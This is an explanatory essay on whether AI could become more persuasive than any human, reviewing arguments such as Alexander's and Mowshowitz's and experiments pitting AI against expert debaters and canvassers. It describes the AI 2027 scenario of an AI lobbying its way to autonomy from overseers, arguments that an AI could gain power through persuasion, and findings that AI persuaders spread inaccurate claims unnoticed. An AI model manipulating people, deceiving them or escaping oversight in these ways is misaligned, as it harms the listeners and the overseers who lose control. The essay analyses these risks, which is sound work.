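# Could AI Persuasion Exceed Any Human Ceiling? The Arguments from Optimization

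## What persuasion is and what would count as a human ceiling

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses through communication, without force, threats or payment. Politics, law, religion and sales all depend on it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that advertising spending passed $700 billion in 2021, roughly 0.75% of world output.

Until recently, only people could persuade by holding a conversation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now change minds this way too. They learn how people use language from hundreds of billions of words or more. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that influencing other people's beliefs is one of the main things language is for. It would be odd if the models had learned nothing about how to do it. People now disagree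 about whether an AI could become far more persuasive than any human has ever been, an ability that many writers call "superpersuasion".

### Where the dispute came from

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the question to a wide public on 25 October 2023. He wrote on X that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it overtook people in general intelligence, with possibly very strange results. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, covered the remark for Fox News the following week. People still quote it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sets it beside a post of October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people (gaming slang for beating someone with a single blow), possibly including him. Altman predicted that AI would surpass humans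 at persuasion but didn't say by how much, and most of the argument since has been about that.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month. By late 2027 the company's system, Agent-5, is winning more and more autonomy from its overseers and the US government. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are deliberately not claiming a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, and that they are unsure it could talk a typical person at a computer terminal into betraying their country. Agent-5 instead does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying" much better than the best humans, for an audience that mostly wanted to trust it already. They add that the plot would still work if Agent-5 had only the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. Scott Alexander has made a separate case for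 superpersuasion that starts from unusually gifted human persuaders.

### What counts as persuasion

People disagree about superpersuasion partly because they define it differently. Some count blackmail, bribery, hypnosis and even drugs. Others picture a chatbot writing a paragraph so persuasive that the reader gives away their house, and conclude that the idea is silly. Both groups may be right about what they have in mind.

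One way to distinguish persuasion from payment and threats is to ask whether the speaker describes the listener's situation or changes it. Telling a homeowner that insulation will cut her heating bill is persuasion. Offering her £500 to install it is payment, and saying you will break her windows if she refuses is a threat. The offer and the threat both use words, but they influence her through the prospect of money or broken windows, and they would work about equally well whoever made them.

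A month-long experiment on Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, shows how much this matters. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes how the site's newsletter writer opened a market on whether users could persuade him to settle it as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and allowed almost any tactic short of crime. Users threatened him with bad ratings, offered cat pictures and sent daily screeds. He gave in on the last day, after pledges of about $4,000 in charitable donations and a long campaign by one user who had a side-bet with his son. One reader concluded that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion, so AI will "trivially" become superhuman at it once it can dig up everyone's secrets. The newsletter writer disagreed, arguing that a test of AI persuasion does not mean very much if it comes down to how much bribe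 money the AI has. In line with his view, the definition used here excludes bribes and blackmail, which makes superhuman persuasion harder to reach, and more interesting if an AI does reach it.

Trade is close to the border of what counts as persuasion. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most real persuasion works by finding an action that benefits both parties and truthfully showing the listener how they would benefit. This is still persuasion as long as the speaker points out the benefit without supplying it. Binder expects AI to become superhuman at finding such actions. If it does, it would be highly persuasive even if it used only honest argument.

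The definition of persuasion used here includes lies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, excludes them. He defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and classes deception as manipulation. That distinction is sensible for ethics but less helpful for asking how far words can move people, because it would not count a fraudster who talks a pensioner out of her savings by posing as her bank as having persuaded her. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a much broader definition that explicitly includes deception, along with attention hijacking, relationship-building and the invention of new religions.

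The persuader also doesn't have to intend anything. Burtell and Woodside drop that condition for AI, citing Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google never meant it to convince anyone of that. Altman has moved in this direction too. In October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

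### How researchers measure it

Suppose researchers ask 2,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that their city should charge cars to enter the centre. The average answer is 45. The researchers then randomly pick 1,000 of them to spend ten minutes talking with someone who argues for the charge. The other 1,000, the control group, chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers again. The people who heard the argument now average 57, and the control group averages 48.

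The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end, or 57 − 48 = 9 percentage points (pp). The first group rose by 12 points, from 45 to 57, but the control group rose by 3 without hearing any argument, perhaps because being asked twice made people think about traffic. Those 3 points therefore don't count as persuasion. Random assignment matters for a similar reason. If people had chosen their own group, those who were already coming to favor the charge might have signed up to hear about it.

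Chance still affects the result. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a wide but realistic spread, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000), or about 2.6 points. So the true effect probably lies between 6.4 and 11.6 points.

If a third group of 1,000 talks with an AI and finishes at 62, the AI's effect is 14 pp and its advantage over the human is 5 pp. Headline writers easily confuse these two numbers. The same method works for actions. If 30% of a control group signs a petition and 38% of a group exposed to persuasion does, the effect is 8 pp.

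However, an average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved by 9, or that a tenth of the listeners moved by 90 and the rest not at all. The second pattern looks much more like a cult leader's record. The scale also limits the effect that can be measured, since with the control group at 48, no message could score above 52. And people may seem persuaded on the day without any lasting change in what they do, a problem that Burtell and Woodside take from the psychologist Carl Hovland's work on persuasion.

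### Three different limits

"Better than any human" can refer to at least two limits, and people often slide from either of them to a third.

The human ceiling is the largest persuasive effect that the best human persuaders achieve on a given task, so its measured value depends on who has been tested. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that beating bored undergraduates in a chat window doesn't make an AI superhuman, just as beating randomly chosen people doesn't make a chess program superhuman. Linch's examples of peak human ability include Bill Clinton talking politics in person and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, but no experiment has tested either of them.

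Human potential is what a person could achieve with more time, better coaching or better tools. It can be well above the record. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, however, the experts could tie an AI limited to human speed and message length.

The listener's limit is the largest effect that any message could have on a given listener, whoever or whatever writes it. To compare it with an experimental result, imagine giving every listener the message that would work best on them and averaging the effects. For the same listeners, topic and conditions, the order is fixed:

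human ceiling ≤ human potential ≤ listener's limit

The conditions matter. Ten minutes of text chat has its own listener's limit, presumably far below that of a ten-year friendship.

Passing the human ceiling is very weak evidence about where the listener's limit lies. Suppose a telephone fraudster who poses as the victim's bank gets 2 people in every 100 to read out a password, and an AI making the same calls gets 3. The AI is now superhuman at this task. The limit might be 4, because the other 96 people would never read out a password whatever the caller said, and then the AI has almost reached it. But if the right words exist for 60 people in 100, the AI is still far below the limit. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, so it shows only that the limit is at least 3.

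Games also differ in how much room they leave for skill. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child, because neither can play the game any better. Chess left a lot of room above the world champion, and computers kept improving after they beat him. Sceptics about superpersuasion think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, or at least that human listeners are too unpredictable and stubborn for skill beyond that of good salespeople to make much difference.

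### Five levels of superpersuasion

A scale that circulates in online discussion of AI risk makes it easier to see what each side is claiming. It has five levels, and the fourth comes in two versions:

1. Subhuman. The AI can convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman.
2. Ordinary human. It persuades about as well as someone in the listener's life who really wants something, or the best car salesman at the local dealership.
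3. Charismatic leader. It matches the most persuasive people in history, and can give a listener goals quite unlike their old ones.
4. Hypnotic. It has a much stronger effect than any human, though still a bounded one. In version 4a it has a charismatic leader's ability and applies it to huge numbers of people at once, fitting the message to each. In version 4b it gets individuals to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible.
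5. Arbitrary behavioural control. It can make a person do anything their body is capable of.

In terms of the three limits, level 3 is roughly the human ceiling at its highest. Level 4 is above that ceiling but still within the listener's limit, and level 5 would in effect mean that listeners have no limit.

Levels 1 and 2 are largely settled, at least for conversations about policy or charity. A mother asking her child to call on Sunday still has advantages that no chatbot has. Few people defend level 5. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The argument for level 5 is that because every action corresponds to some state of the brain, some sequence of sounds might produce that state. Researchers can already build inputs that make an AI model misbehave in specific ways. But they usually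 do so by studying the model's internal numbers, and nobody can read the equivalent from a human brain. A conversation also carries very little information in either direction.

The serious dispute is over levels 3 and 4. Doubters say charisma depends mostly on circumstance. Rasputin's hold on the Russian court owed much to an isolated empress with a haemophiliac son, and Steve Jobs's powers of persuasion had no great effect outside computers and phones. They doubt 4a because they suspect people fall into perhaps a hundred types, so tailoring messages more finely would gain little. They doubt 4b because hypnosis seems to need a willing subject.

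Experiments like those described above are also badly suited to detecting 4a, because its power comes from the number of people reached. An effect of 2 percentage points on a yes-or-no choice changes 20 decisions among 1,000 people and 200,000 among ten million, though the effect per conversation is the same.

The word "superpersuasion" is used for different levels of persuasion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, uses it in a headline for the news that AI had beaten human experts, a result well short of hypnotic persuasion. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even without hypnotic persuasion, an AI could gain power, since twentieth-century dictators needed nothing above level 3. The AI could back many ambitious people and put more effort behind those who were succeeding. If this is right, whether AI can reach hypnotic persuasion matters much less than how much of great persuaders'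 success came from skill that an AI could learn and how much came from luck.

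## Why the best human persuaders may not mark a natural limit

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, made a well-known case in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that AI could become more persuasive than any human has been. The *AI 2027* team argued over whether to include superpersuasion in the scenario. They settled on "weakly predicting" that it is possible, and thought the story would be much the same without it.

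### The bell curve of charisma

Alexander treats charisma as an ordinary skill. Some people have more of it, probably because they learn social skills from fewer encounters than others need, and he expects that a superintelligent AI could learn in the same way. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Charisma follows a bell curve, with most people near the average and a few far above it.
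2. The best persuaders, such as Bill Clinton, stand almost alone at the far end. How far out the very best person lies depends on how many people there are.
3. If a natural limit were holding the best persuaders back, many people would bunch up together just below it.
4. Nobody has noticed such a bunch.
5. It would be a "crazy coincidence" if the limit lay exactly where the supply of people ran out.

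So the limit on persuasion is probably higher. Alexander compares Clinton with the sprinter Usain Bolt. If the laws of nature capped running at 15 mph, many athletes would tie at that speed and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, and the real limit, the speed of light, is more than ten million times his top speed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Alexander co-wrote, makes the same point by comparing populations of different sizes. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. If skill followed an exact bell curve, the top person in 100 would be more than 2.3 standard deviations above average, the top person in a million more than 4.75, and the top person in 8 billion more than 6.3. Someone who had seen only the village would have no idea that anyone could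 be as skilled as Ronald Reagan.

If nobody could be more than 4 standard deviations above average, about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people would be at exactly that level, and Clinton would be one of them. He doesn't seem to have that many equals, although only one person can be president at a time, and equal talent in a less public job would be hard to spot. A limit at 6.3 standard deviations would hold back only about one person, so we wouldn't expect to see a group of equals there. The apparent lack of such a group is therefore evidence against a limit well below the human record, but it can't show whether anything could exceed that record. For that, Alexander relies on the coincidence.

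How surprising it would be for the best human persuaders to be at the natural limit of persuasion depends on where else that limit could have been. Light is vastly faster than Usain Bolt, but no runner will get anywhere near its speed, and the limit for running may not be far above his. Similarly, the relevant limit for persuasion is how far words can move a human listener, and no law of physics determines that.

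Unlike charisma, running speed also has a unit. If runners average 5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, then nine standard deviations above average is 14 metres per second, even though nobody has ever run that fast. Nobody can do the same calculation for charisma. Judges could rank a thousand speakers from best to worst, but the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they are. A statistician can convert the ranks into scores that form a bell curve, as the designers of IQ tests do, or into scores that make the top hundred speakers look identical.

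We could instead measure charisma by persuasive effect, in percentage points, but gains from skill may then shrink towards the top. Suppose that no speaker could shift a certain audience by more than 20 points, that an average speaker shifts it by 8, and that each extra standard deviation of skill closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A speaker 6 standard deviations above average would shift the audience by 17.9 points. An AI twice as far above average would shift it by 19.6, less than 2 points more. Experiments are needed to find out whether real audiences behave like this, and those with expert human persuaders have begun to show how much human skill varies.

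The bell-curve argument therefore shows, at most, that the limit is unlikely to be exactly at the human record. The limit could be one percentage point higher or fifty.

### Hubbard, Hitler and Muhammad

Alexander had made a related argument in an exchange with nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted it could become a "super-Hubbard" able to win over even people who aren't drawn to cults. Alexander replied that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks the most extreme level yet observed is the limit. Socrates might have thought nothing gets colder than about 40°F, because Athens seldom does. Temperature does have a minimum, but physicists used experiment and theory to place it at about −460°F.

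This is a sensible rule about who has to explain their view, but it isn't evidence about where the limit is. Someone who doesn't know the limit shouldn't assume it is at Hubbard's level or far above it. People have also worked seriously at persuasion for thousands of years, with money, sex and power at stake, which is a longer record of effort than refrigeration had in ancient Athens. If the best persuaders have stopped getting better despite that effort, it is at least weak evidence that a limit is nearby.

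Alexander put Hitler one level above Hubbard. Hitler joined a party with about 55 members in 1919 and was ruling Germany within fourteen years. Alexander put Muhammad above Hitler, describing him as a genius at creating movements but not calling him manipulative. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends, and he led Arabia by the time he died. Alexander wrote that the level to worry about is the one above Muhammad's.

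This ladder ranks people by the size of what they built, which depends on more than persuasion. As *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes, converts are hard to get, and religions have grown largely through high birth rates and military conquest. Hitler's party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 and 37% in July 1932. His oratory can't have become fourteen times better in those four years, but Germany had fallen into the Depression.

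Alexander answered that racism and discontent are always around, but there has been only one Hitler. That could still be luck, since a lottery also has only one winner. Sceptics add that famous politicians rise once or twice, in one country. If their success were mostly skill, sceptics would expect someone to have repeated it in several quite different political settings, and nobody has. This is a fair complaint, although there have been few second attempts. Defenders of political talent usually cite Lyndon Johnson, based on Robert Caro's biography.

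*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that luck matters but isn't everything. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for one. Lenin and Hitler both wanted power unusually badly and wrote down their plans years before they carried them out. Such ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, so ambitious people must have been doing something that worked.

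As an invented example, suppose that a million out of a billion adults have that sort of ambition, and that 20 people become dictators, 18 of them from the ambitious million. Ambitious people are then about 9,000 times more likely than others to become dictators. Yet each still has only about a 1 in 56,000 chance, and the figures don't separate the persuasive from the merely ruthless. History's great persuaders show that one person can sometimes gain enormous influence, but they're poor evidence of how much of it came from a skill that an AI could push further.

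### Whether persuasion has a low skill ceiling

Sceptics who liken persuasion to noughts and crosses point out that it lacks the fixed rules and clear results of chess or mathematics, and that it depends on other people's moods, loyalties, debts and quarrels. They say that once a salesperson reaches a fairly low level of skill, success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. If they're right, an AI could still sell a great deal by making more calls, but each call would be no better than a good human's.

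Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most careful version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the world is partly random, and that humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

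The condition about self-interest matters. In the tests Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing at stake. Others could lose a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without an AI persuading them. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably doubt that such results carry over to dangerous requests. They also admit that their prediction is hard to make precise, because they aren't sure how much to allow for small human failings such as limited patience. That is quite a large allowance, since patience is one of the main advantages people expect an AI to have.

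The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It says there isn't really one human level, because each generation's geniuses lose their place to better ones or to people with better tools. In forecasting, a sceptic in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group who outperformed the pundits, and later teams and software did better still. The group concedes that forecasting may now be fairly near its maximum.

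*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds a case where humans had stopped improving for reasons unrelated to randomness. Attempts to predict the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. However, researchers can check a predicted shape against the protein's actual shape, which doesn't change during the attempt as a person's views can during a conversation. The example shows that a human plateau is not enough to conclude that further improvement is impossible, but it doesn't show that persuasion resembles protein folding.

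A better reply is that randomness affects the two tasks Narayanan and Kapoor chose, forecasting and persuasion, in different ways. A forecaster has to predict the outcome, so anything unpredictable lowers the best possible score, whereas a persuader only has to change the odds. Loading a die changes the odds even though nobody can predict the next throw. Similarly, an AI might have no idea which of 1,000 listeners will agree and still persuade 100 more of them than a human would. Noise makes persuasion harder to learn, because a speaker can't easily tell a good pitch from a lucky one, but it doesn't set a maximum for how persuasive a pitch can be. Listeners' stubbornness would set a maximum, so the case for a low ceiling should rest on stubbornness.

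Narayanan comes closer to this in an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, where he doubts that a "magic piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. Perhaps no such text exists, but someone could agree with him and still accept Alexander's milder prediction of another step or two along a line that runs from the coolest kid in a group of school friends, through a really good salesman, to Steve Jobs.

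The AI victory over human experts that Clark reported shows that the experts were not at the limit of persuasion on the topics and under the terms of that contest. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people acting against their own interests, so a win in a policy debate doesn't refute it.

### Whether evolution has already done the work

Another reason to expect that AI could not be much more persuasive than the best humans is that our ancestors' lives depended on persuasion. People who could win allies and mates left more children, while skill at proving theorems made no such difference. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concluded that superhuman mathematics would probably arrive long before superhuman persuasion, but was not very sure, given how well language models already write oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

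The AI Futures Project replies that life on the savanna put no pressure on anyone to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there's no reason to think humans have reached it. This argument works well for forecasting, and the Project says it takes the same view of persuasion. But life on the savanna did put plenty of pressure on people to persuade, which was the point of the objection.

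Humans can be far from the limit of a skill even if our ancestors' lives depended on it. Their lives depended on running as well as persuasion, and a cheetah is still more than twice as fast as Usain Bolt. Evolution produces whatever works well enough with the existing body, and a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on food. Evolution also shaped people to persuade a few dozen acquaintances face to face, not to hold ten thousand text conversations with strangers at once. But it acted on listeners too, and may have made them hard to fool. Our evolutionary history therefore gives some reason to expect smaller gains in persuasion than in mathematics, but not to expect none.

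### One system with everyone's skills

Even if no single style of persuasion can be improved, an AI might beat every human by mastering all the styles. Different people fall for different persuaders. Alexander's examples include Clinton the charmer, Otto von Bismarck the scheming statesman, Jobs the guru and Taylor Swift the beloved celebrity. A reader who is immune to all of them probably has a favourite writer, and Alexander argues that the writer's clear thinking is the kind of charisma that works on that reader, even if the reader sees it as something different. A system that could use any of these styles, and knew which would work on each listener, would persuade more listeners than any one of these people could.

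A system that combined the skills of several great persuaders could win over more people than any one of them, depending on how much their audiences overlap. Say ten persuaders can each win over 10% of the public to some cause. If each appeals to a different tenth, the system could win over everybody. If their appeals are statistically independent, it could win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten succeed with the same gullible tenth, it would still win over only 10%. The system also has to choose the right style for each listener. If it chose at random, it would do no better on average than any one of the ten, whatever the overlap.

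Some of these people's influence doesn't come from skill. Swift's fans have loved her for years, and a stranger with her exact manner would have far less influence. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader points out that the same words work differently from a big, frightening man, a small child and an AI. The reader's examples are Charles Manson, who controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and Daryl Davis, a Black musician who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and got them to leave it. It's hard to see how a chatbot could do what Davis did. Others reply that AI can already produce voices, images and video, or could recruit a charismatic human to speak for it. Alexander pictures a video call with the most attractive person you have ever seen.

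This argument assumes the least about persuasive skill beyond the human level, and its conclusion is correspondingly limited. Each listener hears only what some human could have said, so no one is persuaded more than they could have been by the human best suited to persuade them. A large enough team of people could in principle do the same by matching each listener with the right persuader. An AI could do the whole team's work cheaply, provided it can tell what kind of person each listener is.

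### Mowshowitz's list of advantages

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, gave an unusually full statement of the optimization case in 2024. He had been talking to people who took advanced AI seriously and still thought humans were at or near the limit of persuasion. He found this so absurd that he hardly knew where to start, and his attempts to change their minds failed. His case was that an AI could:

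1. begin by imitating the best human persuaders, who prove that their level is possible;
2. notice and correctly interpret every detailed signal a listener gives;
3. think for as long as it likes before each reply;
4. draw on a vast store of knowledge;
5. search through possible conversations by trying them on simulated people;
6. never make a stupid or emotional mistake.

An AI with all of this, he concluded, would be a "persuasion monster". He left open when it would arrive compared with other abilities.

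The search is the most ambitious item. Mowshowitz has in mind Monte Carlo tree search, which made computers strong at the board game Go. Before each reply, the AI would draft perhaps five candidates, simulate hundreds of conversations that might follow from each, and send the one that most often ended in agreement. It could only sample the possible conversations, because five replies and five reactions at each of ten turns already make about 95 trillion. A Go program can simulate games accurately because it knows the rules exactly, but the accuracy of a simulated conversation depends on how well the AI models the listener.

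The other items are easier to accept but may add less. Imitation alone gets an AI only to the human ceiling. Reading every signal helps a lot on a video call but much less in a text chat, where the listener may type only "ok". Freedom from haste, ignorance and bad temper helps only as much as those failings hurt the best humans, and champion debaters presumably lose few arguments because of bad temper. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached experts tied with a slowed-down AI, which suggests that much of the AI's lead came from how fast and how much it could write.

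Every item on Mowshowitz's list describes a better speaker, but persuasion also depends on the listener. If someone won't budge, a perfect speaker does no better than a mediocre one. His conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that words nobody has yet found would move people much further than the best words so far. The bell-curve argument gives that premise a little support, though it can't be used to estimate how much further. If the premise is true, his list is a fairly convincing account of how an AI might find those words.

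## How AI compares with expert human persuaders

Early experiments mostly found AI and humans about equally persuasive. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* tested messages on issues that divide Americans, with 4,955 participants. Messages by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, were about as persuasive as those by human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

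*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies from before late May 2025, with a total of 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a lead of 0.6 points, with a margin of error from about −1.4 to +2.8.

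That average covers very different experiments. About three-quarters of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Several studies used GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message with no chance to reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The meta-analysis is best read as a record of how older models performed, often without the advantage of conversation.

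### The contest with experts

The contest between AI and champion debaters mentioned earlier comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in November. The study consists of four experiments with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 listeners and 295 human persuaders. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting the data.

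The listeners came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and earned about £12 an hour. A computer randomly matched each one with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Listeners rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

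The AI's easiest opponents were ordinary people from Prolific. The second group had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The third group were debaters who had competed at world championship level. Each had about five practice conversations, roughly an hour and a half in total, to get used to the chat window and to how Prolific users respond. The same debaters later returned after coaching. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The experts could choose issues and research them beforehand, and they competed for £1,000 cash bonuses.

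The AI side used commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training for the contest. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier tests.

AI was more persuasive than every human group. It led the debaters by about 5 percentage points, according to Tadepalli's summary. The canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points. AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (uncertainty range 4.3 to 7.5), which made it nearly twice theirs. Its average lead over all the human persuaders was 5.6 points.

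AI remained more persuasive than humans even when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the people who quit before answering the final questions. In the first two experiments, slightly fewer people quit conversations with AI than with humans, which could have distorted the comparison because people who dislike a conversation may be the ones who quit. Human persuaders did no worse in their later conversations than in their earlier ones, so tiredness doesn't explain AI's advantage.

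### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

After the debaters lost, the researchers gave them a coaching tool. AI still won, even though the debaters could now practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their own record and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations.

The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. The constrained version had to average about 51 words per reply and wait about 92 seconds before each one, matching the debaters' averages in the first experiment.

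This was harder to arrange than it sounds, because language models don't reliably write to a given length. Some kept overshooting and others undershooting. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already finished. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Averaging 45 words over the remaining 60% would bring its overall average to 51.

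With these limits, the AI's persuasive effect fell by about 4 points, and the coached debaters tied with it. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7. They also found it more human than before. The limits seem to have reduced how informative the AI was more than how likable it was.

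### How much more facts can add

An automated system picked out each checkable claim and looked it up on the web. Unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and constrained AI made about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of this number, called claim density, so each doubling went with roughly the same gain.

Going from 12 claims to 37, about 3.1 times as many, coincided with a gain of about 4 points. Another 4 points would require 3.1 times as many again, or about 114 claims, and 4 more after that would require about 350. The gain per extra claim would fall from about one-sixth of a point in the first step to about one-twentieth in the second.

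The listener would probably run out of time before reaching 114 claims. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which an ordinary reader finishes in seven or eight minutes. With the same density of claims, 114 would take about 5,400 words and more than 20 minutes to read, but the conversations usually lasted 14 minutes. An AI could pack its claims more tightly, as the constrained version did, with about one every 26 words instead of one every 48. But people can take in only so many facts in a quarter of an hour, and nobody has tested whether the pattern continues to 114 claims.

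It's also not certain that the facts themselves make AI persuasive. Slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its answers and the number of claims it made, all at the same time. In their June version, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI was still more persuasive than humans who made the same number of claims. The difference was only 0.9 points, which could easily have been chance. This fits the idea that facts matter, but people may also be responding to long, thorough answers that make the writer look like an expert.

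The 2025 experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because a computer randomly chose each AI's strategy. When told to provide facts and evidence, the AI moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than asking for facts. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across strategies was 0.76, but its margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be weak or almost perfect.

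Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 contest, some models were more accurate than the humans and others far less accurate, but listeners barely noticed. The correlation between how inaccurate the claims were and how listeners judged them was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. An AI that writes 37 claims in 15 minutes leaves its listener about 20 seconds for each, including time spent typing replies, which is too little for most people to check them.

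### What this means for the bell-curve argument

The human persuaders were about equally effective. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, after accounting for chance, the persuaders' individual effects had a spread of only about 0.7 points. The best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

Correcting for chance matters a lot here. If a canvasser has 50 conversations and listeners' changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, luck alone will typically throw the canvasser's average off by nearly 3 points. Someone who looked brilliant might just have met unusually agreeable people. For the same reason, the experiment could have missed one or two people who really were exceptional.

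In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argued that a natural limit on persuasion would make the best persuaders bunch together just below it. The best humans in this contest did bunch together, at about 10 points, but AI moved listeners by almost 14. It therefore seems safe to infer that the bunching didn't mark the limit of how far listeners could be moved. The humans may have bunched together because they all type at about the same speed.

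These results weaken the argument that similar human performances show persuasion has nearly reached its maximum. They also give little support to Alexander's picture of persuasion as a long scale with Bill Clinton near the top. If 0.7 points is the standard deviation of human skill in text chat, someone six standard deviations above average would gain only 4.2 points over the average persuader. Added to the human average of 7.3 points, that makes 11.5, which is still below the AI's result. The AI did better by writing more, which is different from having more human charm.

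The contest doesn't appear to show that AI chooses its words better than people do. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, coached debaters matched it. If the AI had a much better way to argue, it would probably have kept at least part of its lead in 51-word messages. This inference is weaker than the first. The models followed a single strategy that depends on supplying a lot of information, so short messages may have been especially bad for them. The debaters had also studied what the AI would have said, so they may have learned some of the skill that let them tie from the AI itself.

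This matters more to the wider argument about superpersuasion than the size of the AI's lead. Most of the advantages on Mowshowitz's list, such as reading every signal and searching through possible replies, are supposed to help an AI find better words. The contest mostly tested a different advantage, throughput. It shows that listeners could be persuaded further than human typists had persuaded them, but leaves open whether better words could persuade them further still.

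### Getting people to give money

Because people can change a survey answer without giving up any money, the researchers measured donations in the fourth experiment. They gave each listener a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve.

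In the June version of the results, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per listener compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts. In the November revision, the AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'.

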